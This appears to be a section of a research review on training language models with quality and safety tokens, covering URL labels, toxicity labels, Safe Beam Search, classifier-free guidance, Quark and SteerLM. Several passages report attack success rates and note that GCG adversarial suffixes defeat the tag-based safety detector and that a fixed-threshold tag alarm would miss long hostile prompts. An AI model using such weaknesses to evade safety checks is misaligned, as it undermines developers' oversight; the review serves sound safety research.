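The closest test to a full swap in these works uses web addresses. Gao and colleagues gave their finished 1.6-billion-parameter model the same questions with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, using prompts that contained no examples.

| Benchmark | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
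| ARC-Easy | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

The addresses changed the results in the expected direction on all four benchmarks, by up to 7.3 points, a difference that chance would rarely produce with samples of 1,000 questions. So the model still responded to addresses after a cooldown of 16 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues don't report the same swap for a standard model, which may also have learned what 4chan is like from its training text.

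They did make that comparison with invented addresses, such as "www.factquizmaster.com", chosen to suit each benchmark. These raised the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the standard model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. No document came from an invented site, so the labelled model must have responded to the words in the site's name. A model trained with random strings as labels would have no such words to respond to, although it learned just as much from its training text. Labels therefore only had to group the documents to help the model learn, but an unseen label has to mean something to steer it.

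Gao and colleagues also repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity measurement. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address lowered toxicity in both models, and more in the labelled one. They compared this address only with no address, so the result does not show how much toxicity would differ between two sites' addresses.

The evidence for quality scores is weaker. Fan and colleagues tried only one label, "Quality Score: 5", which raised the benchmark average from 46.6% to 47.0%. Nearly all the increase came from CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose from 41.0% to 44.3%. Standard training reached 45.1% on that benchmark without a label, so the label recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training with quality scores.

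GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also rated continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history from 1 to 10. With ordinary sampling, the label left the average for health at 8.20 and raised the average for history from 5.36 to 5.67. A standard model given the same words went from 8.37 to 8.22 for health and from 5.52 to 5.68 for history. The labelled model's rise for history is larger than the standard deviation of repeated ratings, about 0.2, but the standard model ended at almost the same rating. These results are therefore little evidence that training with quality scores taught the model to follow them.

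Fan and colleagues conclude that topic labels steer the model even though they don't speed up learning. Including a suitable topic in the prompt raised benchmark results by 0.8 points, which is weak support for steering. In the GPT-4o ratings, however, topic labels had a clear effect only with a special decoding method that exaggerates the label's influence.

A higher quality label may not produce better output. Cui and colleagues report that performance on code did not rise steadily with the quality level, and they suspect that their scorer rated conventional boilerplate highly. If so, the scorer's error was systematic, and a user who asked for "high" would get more boilerplate.

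Fan and colleagues never prompted their model with a score of 3, and *Beyond URLs* tested its models only with an empty label. Changing the score from 5 to 3 would be easy, but it might have little effect even on a model that followed the scores perfectly, because every page with a score of 3 had already passed a filter for educational value. Prompting with a score of 0 would not help, since that label was absent from training. A convincing swap test would need a model also trained on the pages the filter removed.

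## Tags on only part of the data, and decoding that strengthens their effect

Korbak et al. put a token before 99% of their sentences, and Gao et al. and Fan et al. each labelled 90% of their text. A developer may want to tag far less, either to keep the model usable without a token or because only the bad text seems worth marking. If the token then has only a weak effect, the developer can strengthen it at inference by changing how words are chosen from the model's probabilities.

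### How rare a token can be

Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, Google named its toxicity classifier, Perspective API, but not the threshold or the length of text it scored, and explained the tokens too briefly for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a major developer thought the tokens worth using, but not how many a model needs.

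Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, varied how much of the corpus carried labels. They split the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with the Perspective API. They counted samples that scored at least 0.5 (4.1% of the corpus) as toxic and those below 0.1 (34.6%) as non-toxic. The labels were phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post", and samples with scores in between never had one. In every run, 90% of the toxic samples, or 3.7% of all samples, carried a label. The non-toxic label appeared on 3.8%, 17.3% or 31.1% of all samples, depending on the run.

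The models then continued about 100,000 prompts, 25 times each, with up to 20 tokens per continuation. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. In the last three columns, the prompt began with the non-toxic label.

| Parameters | Training samples | Standard training | Label on 3.8% | Label on 17.3% | Label on 31.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 96 million | 36% | 23% | 16% | 15% |
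| 357 million | 150 million | 35% | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 96 million | 37% | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| 1.3 billion | 150 million | 37% | 18% | 15% | 14% |

When the prompt had no label, the labelled models scored between 32% and 34%, so the label had a large effect within each model. Even at 3.8% coverage, the label roughly halved the larger model's rate. The smaller model needed more labelled text to get the same benefit. An 8.3-billion-parameter model with 31.1% coverage went from 30% without the label to 11% with it.

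Longer training did not make up for low coverage. With 3.8% of samples labelled non-toxic, training on 150 million samples instead of 96 million raised the number of labelled texts from 3.6 to 5.7 million, yet the label worked slightly less well at both model sizes. Each figure seems to come from one run, so the decline may be due to chance. Still, these results give no sign that the label's effect depends only on the number of labelled texts.

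The labels were ordinary English, which may be why so few were enough. The model could learn what "toxic" and "respectable" mean from the rest of the corpus, whereas a newly invented token gets all its meaning from the texts it labels. A standard model might therefore respond to the same phrases, but Prabhumoye and colleagues don't report testing this. In the smaller model, though, the label's effect grew as more of the data was labelled, so at least part of the effect came from the labelled training. The researchers also never put the toxic label in a prompt, so they compared a label with no label rather than running a full swap test.

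They also tried a numerical label with two values, "toxicity: 0.1" for non-toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic ones. In the smaller model, it cut the toxic share to 20%, 18% and 14% as coverage rose through the same three levels. Prabhumoye and colleagues considered the middle level the best, but their average covered eleven tasks, most of which were unrelated to writing less toxic text.

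Replacing the two values with each sample's own score, to two decimal places, removed most of the effect. The toxic share fell by only 7% in relative terms, compared with 36% for the two-value label. (The detailed results give 50% for the two-value label, so the 36% may come from a different setting.) The labelled samples were now spread across about 60 different scores, and most differences between scores, such as 0.03 and 0.07, meant very little.

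### What a missing tag means

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged only unsafe text. They inserted copies of a special warning tag at random positions in each passage their classifiers found unsafe, with the tags amounting to 5% of the passage's length. They trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on this data, which they had also changed in several other ways.

With a one-sided tag, there is no token for *good*, so a user who wants safe text can only leave the tag out. The effect of leaving it out depends on how much of the unsafe text the developer tagged. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 texts are unsafe.

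| Unsafe texts that carry the tag | Unsafe share of the untagged text |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

The absence of a tag means "safe" in the top row but little more than "unlabelled" in the bottom row, where the untagged text is almost as unsafe as the whole corpus. The tag means "unsafe" in every row, so a swap test that compares output with and without it would show a large difference in all four cases. A developer could easily take that difference as proof that leaving the tag out produces safe text.

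Maini and colleagues needed to catch nearly all the unsafe text, so they used two classifiers and kept the higher score. As a result, some harmless text also gets the tag. One model they tried as a scorer rated an article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, partly because of "potential radiation exposure" from the sun.

Even when a missing label does imply clean text, a model may not learn this fully. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' runs with 3.8% coverage, only about 0.45% of the unlabelled samples were toxic, because most of the toxic ones had a label. The unlabelled text was nearly as clean as the training data for their filtered models, in which they had replaced every toxic sample with a non-toxic one. The filtered models produced toxic text for 29% to 31% of prompts, and standard models for 35% to 37%. The labelled models, when prompted without a label, did so for 32% to 34%,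 about halfway between the two.

A developer can avoid the ambiguity by explicitly marking when a feature is absent. Castillo and colleagues give each group of features three states: present, absent and not mentioned. A user can then ask for text without a feature, or not mention the feature if they have no preference.

### Safe Beam Search uses the tag as a detector

The model in *Safety Pretraining* also learns to predict the warning tag, since the tag is part of the training text. If the tag fills 5% of the positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, a perfectly trained model gives it the probability

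p(tag next | prefix) = 0.05 × p(passage is unsafe | prefix).

The model can therefore act as its own safety classifier. Like Yang and Klein's separate classifier, it predicts the score of the finished passage.

Maini and colleagues use this estimate in a decoding method they call Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, k, extends each with several likely next tokens, and keeps the k most probable results. The safe version adds a check before the selection:

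1. Extend each of the k texts with its most probable next tokens.
2. Compute the total log-probability of every extended text.
3. For every extended text, compute the probability that the warning tag would come next.
4. Discard the half for which that probability is highest.
5. From the rest, keep the k texts with the highest total log-probability.

Suppose k is 1, the prompt is "The man who sold me this kettle is", and the search considers four words. The numbers are invented.

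| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows |
|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.35 | 0.040 |
| useless | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| friendly | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| retired | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

Ordinary beam search would choose "stupid". Safe Beam Search discards "stupid" and "useless", then chooses "friendly" because it is more probable than "retired".

The check discards half of the candidates regardless of how safe they are. After a harmless prompt, it discards good words because of tiny differences in the tag's probability. If every likely continuation is harmful, half of them still pass. The search also needs much more computation than ordinary sampling. With ten texts and ten candidate tokens for each, the model has to look one step past each of 100 candidates for every token it writes.

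Safe Beam Search never puts the tag in the prompt, so a good result from it doesn't show that the tag changes what the model writes. In a perfect model, Bayes' rule means that if some words make the tag more probable, the tag must make those words more probable. But a real model learns to predict the tag and to write after it from different positions in the text, and it could do the first well and the second badly. Such a model would fail a swap test and still work with Safe Beam Search.

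### How much the tag contributed

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Right after pretraining, in a test that had models continue harmful text, the rate was 44% for a standard model and 11% for theirs. Safety training with example conversations then brought the rate close to zero for all the models. The differences returned after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

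| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The above, plus the warning tag, with Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewritten and added text. The bottom row adds both the tag and the search, so the fall from 20.0% to 8.4% is their combined effect, and the search may account for most of it.

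A comparison of early and late tags has a similar problem. A model with tags in its pretraining data had an attack success rate of about 8%, while a model with tags added only in fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags have to be part of pretraining. But the late-tagged model had standard pretraining, and the 8% matches the result for the model with all the changes to the data, which include rewritten text, refusals and moral education as well as tags. If the 8% does come from that model, the other changes could explain much of the gap, since a model with those changes and no tags had a rate of 20.0%.

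Maini and colleagues also tried inserting the tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. They give no figures for the other two and no results for different ways of placing the tag.

In theory, the tag rate should not affect Safe Beam Search, because changing it scales the tag's probability by the same factor for every candidate and leaves their order the same. But it can affect learning. At 5%, the first tag in an unsafe passage comes after about 20 tokens, and at 10% after about 10. After that, the model can use the earlier tag to identify the passage as unsafe, so later tags don't train it to recognise unsafe text from the words alone, which it usually has to do at inference.

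A high rate also makes the absence of tags more informative. For example, the wording of an untagged 100-token prompt might make it 99% likely to be unsafe. With a 5% rate, an unsafe training passage of that length would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing no tags, so a perfect model would lower its estimate from 99% to 37%. With a 10% rate the estimate would fall to 0.3%, and with a 3% rate only to 82%. The order of the candidates again stays the same, but the probabilities that the search compares become very small, and a real model may estimate them badly. A developer who used the tag's probability as an alarm, with a fixed threshold, would miss many long hostile prompts.

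### When in training to introduce the tag

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same datasets and model size but varied when the interventions began. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of those tokens, then on a mixture that included the rewritten text, the refusals and the tagged unsafe text. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

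The best starting point depended on the decoding method. With standard sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe after pretraining. With Safe Beam Search, starting at 0% gave the lowest attack success rates at all three stages.

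Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs all of training to connect the tag reliably with unsafe text, and that the search depends on this connection. Their analysis of the models' internal activations fits this explanation: a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe text best in the model that had started earliest, and more clearly when the training text included tags. For standard sampling, they suggest that a model learns safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language.

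Models that started earlier also saw more tagged text, though. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that more of the safety data did not consistently make models safer. Their argument holds for standard sampling, where an intermediate start gave the best result, but is much weaker for Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged text did best. Training models on the same number of tagged passages, placed in different parts of training, would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

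The one exception to the advantage of an early start came when the researchers attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues call the result surprising. It suggests that the tag's probability is not a dependable detector when an adversary chooses the input.

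The search also made the early-start models refuse slightly more harmless requests. Some of these refusals happened when the model produced the warning tag itself and generation stopped. A developer can replace such an output with a standard refusal message.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the change in a model's output caused by putting the tag in the prompt. It therefore needs a model that responds to the tag, whereas Safe Beam Search needs one that can predict it. Classifier-free guidance comes from image generators, where an earlier version used a separate classifier to push the picture towards its label. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*.

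At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next word w twice, with the token and without it. For the token *good*, the guided score is

log p(w | prefix) + γ × [log p(w | prefix, *good*) − log p(w | prefix)].

The scores are then turned back into probabilities. The number γ sets the strength of the token's effect. At 0 the token has no effect, at 1 the result is ordinary conditional generation, and above 1 the output shifts further in the same direction.

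The bracket is the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule for quality tokens, and guidance raises that ratio to the power γ.

Suppose that only three words can follow "The man who sold me this kettle was", with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Without a token | With *good* (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| busy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
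| rude | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

For "rude", the token halves the probability, a gap of −0.69 in natural logarithms. Setting γ = 2 doubles the gap to −1.39. Adding this to log 0.40 gives −2.30, which corresponds to 0.10. The three results add up to 1.18, so dividing 0.10 by 1.18 gives a final probability of 0.08.

The token makes "busy" slightly more probable, but "busy" is less probable at γ = 3 than at γ = 1 because "patient" gains so much more probability. Strong guidance concentrates the output on the few words most typical of the label, so the text becomes less varied.

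### What guidance can and cannot repair

If the model gives every word the same probability with and without the token, the bracket is zero, and so is its product with any γ. Guidance therefore can't help a model that ignores the token completely. This includes the perfect model in the earlier example, where one label covered a whole document and the hostile prompt had already determined that label.

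Guidance can help when the token has a weak effect in the right direction, as it does after random label noise. In the earlier example, a document is 99% likely to be bad, judging by its prefix, and 10% of labels are flipped. The token *good* multiplies the odds of a good continuation by 9, which still leaves a 92% chance of a bad one. If the next word determines whether the document is good or bad, guidance with γ = 2 multiplies the odds by 81 and cuts that chance to 55%. With γ = 3 it falls to 12%. The guided model no longer matches the distribution of its training data, but it more often produces the good text the user asked for.

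Guidance amplifies systematic scorer errors in the same way. With the earlier scorer that was biased against one religion, guidance would make the model write about that religion even less often.

The formula also needs a reliable prediction without the token. Developers of image generators train for this by removing the label at random from some examples. Sanchez and colleagues point out that language models usually don't need this step. They train on limited stretches of text, so they already learn to predict words without the text that preceded each stretch. A user's prompt is also earlier text, so the model can make predictions without it too.

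That argument fails for a quality token that was on every training text. The model's prediction without the token may be poor, as it was for Gao and colleagues' model, which was trained with an address on every document. Guidance measures the token's effect against this prediction, so it would exaggerate the prediction's faults along with the effect. Leaving some training text unlabelled fixes the problem, and the 1% of sentences that Korbak and colleagues left unlabelled would have served this purpose.

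However, the unlabelled text should be a random sample. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' highest-coverage runs, most of the unlabelled text had middling toxicity scores, so guidance would exaggerate the difference between clean and middling text.

A developer who has two tokens can do without unlabelled text by starting from *bad*:

log p(w | prefix, *bad*) + γ × [log p(w | prefix, *good*) − log p(w | prefix, *bad*)].

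Sanchez and colleagues call the text in the *bad* position a negative prompt. The same formula could work with a one-sided warning tag, by putting the tag in the *bad* position and no tag in the *good* position. This would move the model away from tagged text and towards untagged text, which is useful only if the untagged text is mostly safe.

### Guidance in practice

Most of the evidence for language models concerns ordinary prompts. In one example from Sanchez and colleagues, the chatbot GPT4All was told to answer enthusiastically and asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. With normal sampling it gave a flat summary, but with γ = 5 it began "Oh my goodness!" The instruction must already have affected the probabilities, but too little to notice in the ordinary answer. A model that seems insensitive to an instruction in a few samples may therefore still respond to it slightly, and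 comparing its next-token probabilities with and without the instruction would reveal a difference that can be amplified.

Sanchez and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with γ = 1.5, treating the question as the condition, and accuracy rose on most of them. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The method also needs nearly twice the computation, because the model makes two predictions for each word.

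Strong guidance can damage the text. Moderate guidance improved accuracy when models had to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. At higher strengths, more of the answers were wrong, though they still had the right format.

Rare words are a particular risk. A word might have probability 0.000001 without the token and 0.0001 with it. Both probabilities are negligible, and the model may well have estimated them badly. But their ratio is 100, so with γ = 3 the word's weight becomes 0.000001 × 100³ = 1, as much as all the words together had before guidance. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) excludes any word that is too improbable under the ordinary prompt, whatever its guided score. This rule isn't derived from the formula, but it worked well in practice.

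Fan and colleagues provide the closest test with learned quality tokens. Their training text included some empty labels, so their models learned to make proper predictions without a label. They chose γ = 1.5 after trying several values, and had GPT-4o rate the continuations for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Their topic labels had a clear effect with this method. Quality scores had hardly changed the ratings with ordinary sampling, so the method had a smaller effect to strengthen, and γ = 1.5 makes a gap only 50% larger.

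Fan and colleagues did not run their benchmarks with guidance. They argue that guided probabilities no longer represent what the model has learned, and that tests based on them are therefore meaningless. Sanchez and colleagues ran such tests anyway and found gains, which suggests that guided probabilities can still be used to pick out right answers, even though they are poor estimates of how often a word would occur.

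Guidance with learned quality scores is more developed for images than for text, because guidance is the standard way to generate pictures that match a description. *MIRO* (2025) trains an image generator on several reward scores at once, extending earlier work that used a single score for how well a picture matched its caption. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have requested high and low quality scores from a language model at a range of guidance strengths. Such a test would show whether a weak quality token has a small effect in the right direction or no effect.

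## Fine-tuning on reward bins

In some ways, fine-tuning suits quality tokens better than pretraining does. One token covers a short reply instead of a whole web page, and the model can write new examples for labels missing from the existing data. Among systems from 2022 and 2023, Quark used five levels, SteerLM used ten and OpenChat used two. All three also changed the label at inference, which most of the pretraining studies did not.

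### How Quark works

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, fine-tuned a language model on its own writing, sorted by reward. The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. The model continues each training prompt, and a scorer gives every continuation a reward.
2. The algorithm adds the results to a pool, sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into K equal bins. Each bin has its own reward token.
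3. The model trains on text from all the bins, with the matching token in the input.
4. The model writes new continuations under the top token, and the cycle starts again with scoring.

For a prompt x and a continuation y from bin k, training maximises

log p(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ D( p₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<t₎, r_k) ),

where r_k is the bin's token, p₀ is the original model and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. It pulls the output under every token towards the same p₀, so a large β should also narrow the differences between tokens.

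Training samples the reward bins with equal probability, so no bin's token is rare. The toxicity runs used five bins (K = 5). For a 20-token continuation, a label with five equally common values can reduce the loss by up to log₂ 5 / 20 ≈ 0.12 bit per token, about 200 times the limit for a balanced document label in Korbak and colleagues' data.

The bins are relative. In the invented example below, the pool starts with one text per bin, and each round adds five texts generated by conditioning on the top token.

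| Token | Average reward, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (top) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 (bottom) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The top token marks the best fifth of the pool at the time, not a fixed level of quality. The text that scored 0.97 has the top token in round 1 but drops to token 4 by round 2 because the pool then contains better texts.

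When the whole pool is sorted together, most continuations of hostile prompts land in the low bins because they tend to score badly. The prompt then partly predicts the token, which is the redundancy described earlier, and few examples with the top token pair a hostile prompt with a clean reply. Sampling under the top token for every prompt helps add such examples. Chai and colleagues likewise found that newly written examples improved control more than repeating old ones.

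### Less toxic text, by the scorer's measure

Lu and colleagues started from GPT-2 large and scored its text with the Perspective API. They trained on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead language models to produce toxic text. They tested on 10,000 other prompts from the collection, all non-toxic. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no reward tokens.

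| Model | Toxic, test prompts | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 |

Quark also had lower perplexity than several older methods, but that comparison looks unreliable because the two sets of results apparently come from different ways of measuring perplexity. Lu and colleagues copied the older methods' results from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which reported a perplexity of 25.5 for GPT-2. They gave a different value for GPT-2 but left the other values unchanged.

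Human judges found smaller differences in toxicity than the Perspective API measured. On the test prompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. The result was 12% each way against both PPO and a GPT-2 model trained further on clean web text, although the Perspective API put the latter's toxicity probability at 0.360, ten times Quark's. Most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless from any model, so pairwise judgments can easily miss differences between models. But Quark was trained on Perspective API scores and the model trained on clean web text was not, so some of Quark's measured advantage may come from fitting that scorer.

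### What the ablations isolate

Lu and colleagues then changed how the model explores (writes new text for the pool) and which bins it trains on. The results below come from validation prompts. The last column shows the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text.

| Source of new text | Bins used in training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
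| Top token | All | 0.035 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Random token | All | 0.109 | 12.4 | 0.80 |
| Original GPT-2 | All | 0.183 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| Top token | Best only | 0.014 | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| No token | Best only | 0.146 | 14.2 | 0.73 |

The run that took all its new text from the original GPT-2 is close to ordinary conditional training, because the model never learned from its own improved writing. It still reduced the toxicity probability to 0.183, from about 0.52 for GPT-2 on the test prompts. Most of the reduction didn't need the feedback loop, but the loop cut the remaining probability by another factor of five. Generating new text with random reward tokens gave 0.109, since much of that text was conditioned on tokens for mediocre or bad writing.

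Training on the best bin alone produced the least toxic text, but also the least varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the highest-scoring samples. Including the lower bins evidently helps keep the writing varied, though it makes the text slightly more toxic.

The value of 0.146 is weaker evidence for reward tokens than it seems. That run removed the token and also trained only on the best bin, so its natural comparison is the 0.014 run, not the full method at 0.035. In the 0.014 run, every training text had the same token, so the token carried no information about reward. The tenfold difference must have another cause. Perhaps adding a new trainable vector to the input made it easier for the model to move away from GPT-2's original behavior. The ablations don't include a run with all five bins and randomly shuffled tokens, which would test whether the labels matter.

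More bins lowered toxicity further and made the language slightly worse. Lu and colleagues explain this by the higher average reward of a narrower top bin, which is consistent with the binning calculation. Exploration probably compounds the effect, because each round starts from a more selective request. They measured this only under the top token, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell ten neighbouring bins apart.

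### Every token improves, but the order holds

Unlike Korbak and colleagues' paper, Quark reports a measurement under every token. Lu and colleagues tracked toxicity on validation prompts for each reward token during training. Toxicity fell steadily under all of them, including the lowest. At any point in training, it also fell steadily from the worst token to the best. So the model was using its tokens and had learned their order, not just the difference between the two extremes.

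Late in training, even the lowest token produced cleaner text than it had at the start. Someone who compared the model only with GPT-2 would have attributed this improvement to the top token.

In the invented pool, too, all five averages rise and stay in order, because cleaner text moves into the lower bins. A further reason in a real model is that the tokens share almost all of the model's parameters, so training on clean text under one token can affect the others.

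Lu and colleagues suggest a practical use for this sensitivity. Before releasing a model, a developer could erase the vectors for the low-reward tokens so that users can't request toxic text with them. However, what the model learned about toxic writing would remain in its other weights.

### When rewards in the pool converge

Tokens can stay in the same order while the differences between them become too small to matter. In the invented pool, the gap between the top and bottom tokens shrinks from 0.87 to 0.51 in two rounds, and the gap between the top two shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. Lu and colleagues report that the order held but do not analyse how the gaps changed, so what follows is inference.

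If the rewards in the pool are roughly normally distributed, the top and bottom of five equal bins differ by 2.8 standard deviations on average. When the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.02, a perfect model's gap between those bins falls from 0.56 to 0.056. Cutting by quantile hides this drop because it always fills five bins, however similar the texts are.

The token could still carry up to 2.32 bits about the text, but more and more of that information would reflect the scorer's quirks. In a swap test, changing the token might then change the wording but not the quality.

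Quark keeps old samples in its pool, which partly protects it from losing its examples of bad writing. After nine rounds of exploration that each add one new text per prompt, a tenth of the pool is still the original model's writing. A developer who discarded old text would lose the bad examples sooner. Fixed thresholds would keep the meaning of each token constant, but the low bins would receive few new examples as the model improved.

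Lu and colleagues also deliberately kept a range of quality in another experiment, which used eight bins to reduce repetition. They generated half of the new text by always choosing the most probable word, which often leads to loops, and half by random sampling, so the pool contained both repetitive and varied text.

### Prompts that pull against the requested sentiment

Quark's sentiment experiment shows how far a prompt can outweigh the requested sentiment. It reused a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, who had GPT-2 write 25 continuations for each of a set of web page openings. They labeled a prompt neutral if 12 or 13 of its continuations were positive, and negative if all 25 were negative. The labels are therefore based on what GPT-2 wrote rather than on human judgments of the prompts.

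The table shows the share of positive continuations when each method aimed for positive text.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned only on positive reviews | 79.8% | 43.8% |
| PPO | 94.1% | 43.1% |
| Quark | 95.0% | 46.6% |

A negative prompt cut Quark's success rate by about half and CTRL's by more than two thirds. However, PPO and the model trained only on positive reviews also left more than half of the continuations negative, and they have no quality token to ignore. The prompt's effect is therefore not limited to models that use quality tokens. Some prompts may have few natural positive continuations.

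The baseline is probably exactly zero because of how the prompts were selected. If GPT-2 continued a prompt positively 3% of the time, there would still be a 47% chance that all 25 samples were negative. A fresh set of samples would include a few positive ones, so a small part of every method's score on negative prompts may not come from steering.

The benchmark also includes a swap test for CTRL. When Liu and colleagues steered the same model towards negative text, the positive share on neutral prompts was 37.6%, a drop of 24 points out of a possible 100. Quark's corresponding figure was 2.8%, but its two results don't form a swap test because they come from different models. Quark always uses the top token at test time, so reversing the goal meant reversing the reward and training another model.

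The comparison with CTRL is also unfair, because Quark trained on the benchmark's kind of prompt and against the same classifier that scored the results, while CTRL learned its codes in pretraining from whatever labels the data contained. Human judges did agree with the classifier on the direction of the difference, rating Quark's text more positive than CTRL's in 46% of comparisons and less positive in 12%.

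### SteerLM and its seven dials

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single reward with seven attributes, each scored from 0 to 9: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. The label is ordinary text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", and the model learns to write a reply given the label and the user's prompt.

The ratings came from volunteers in the Open Assistant project, who had scored 48,800 conversations. Dong and colleagues first trained a model to predict these ratings, then used it to label both the original conversations and 348,600 others that had no ratings. They trained a second model on the labelled conversations. Near the end, in a step borrowed from reinforcement learning, the second model wrote new replies with quality set to 9, the rating model scored them, and the second model trained on the replies labelled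 with those scores.

They tested each version on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, and expressed the score as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Version of the 43-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant data without labels | 79.7% |
| With the volunteers' ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| With further training on the 3,400 best replies | 98.1% |
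| With predicted ratings instead of the volunteers' | 102.7% |
| With the additional conversations | 103.7% |
| With the model's own new replies | 104.2% |

Adding the ratings accounted for most of the gain. The data stayed the same, so a model that ignored its labels should have scored about 80%. But GPT-4 tends to rate longer replies higher, and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters compared with ChatGPT's 1,193. Some of the gain may come from requesting a style that it rates highly.

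Predicted ratings worked better than the volunteers' ratings they were based on. Dong and colleagues attribute this to noise in the volunteers' ratings, since volunteers misread instructions and apply different standards, and a model that predicts their typical rating smooths out these differences. However, the rating model's errors are systematic, so the language model can still learn them.

Dong and colleagues ran a swap test on toxicity. They took the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, requested four toxicity levels, and scored the output with the Perspective API.

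| Requested toxicity | Average score of the replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The scores rise in the right order, but more than half of the increase comes between 0 and 3. Even at the maximum, the average is far below 0.5, the value at which Liu and colleagues count a text as toxic. The paper gives no margin of error for these averages. Perhaps very toxic replies were rare in training. The other attributes may also have kept the scores low, because the default request sets quality and helpfulness to 9, and few replies in the data can have been both excellent and highly toxic. Repeating the sweep with a low quality rating would test the second explanation.

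The humour setting also changes replies unevenly. When the user asked for a joke, the model told one at level 9 but said it didn't know any at level 6 or below. When asked how to spend a day, it gave a plain list at levels 0 to 3, added a quip about brushing one's teeth at level 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at level 9. Two prompts can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the ten levels don't produce ten distinguishable kinds of reply.

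### From ten levels to five

NVIDIA's next version used five levels instead of ten. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced a new dataset with ratings from 0 to 4 and rescaled the Open Assistant ratings to match. The switch to fewer levels wasn't based on evidence that ten were too many. The base model and training data also changed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the coarser scale.

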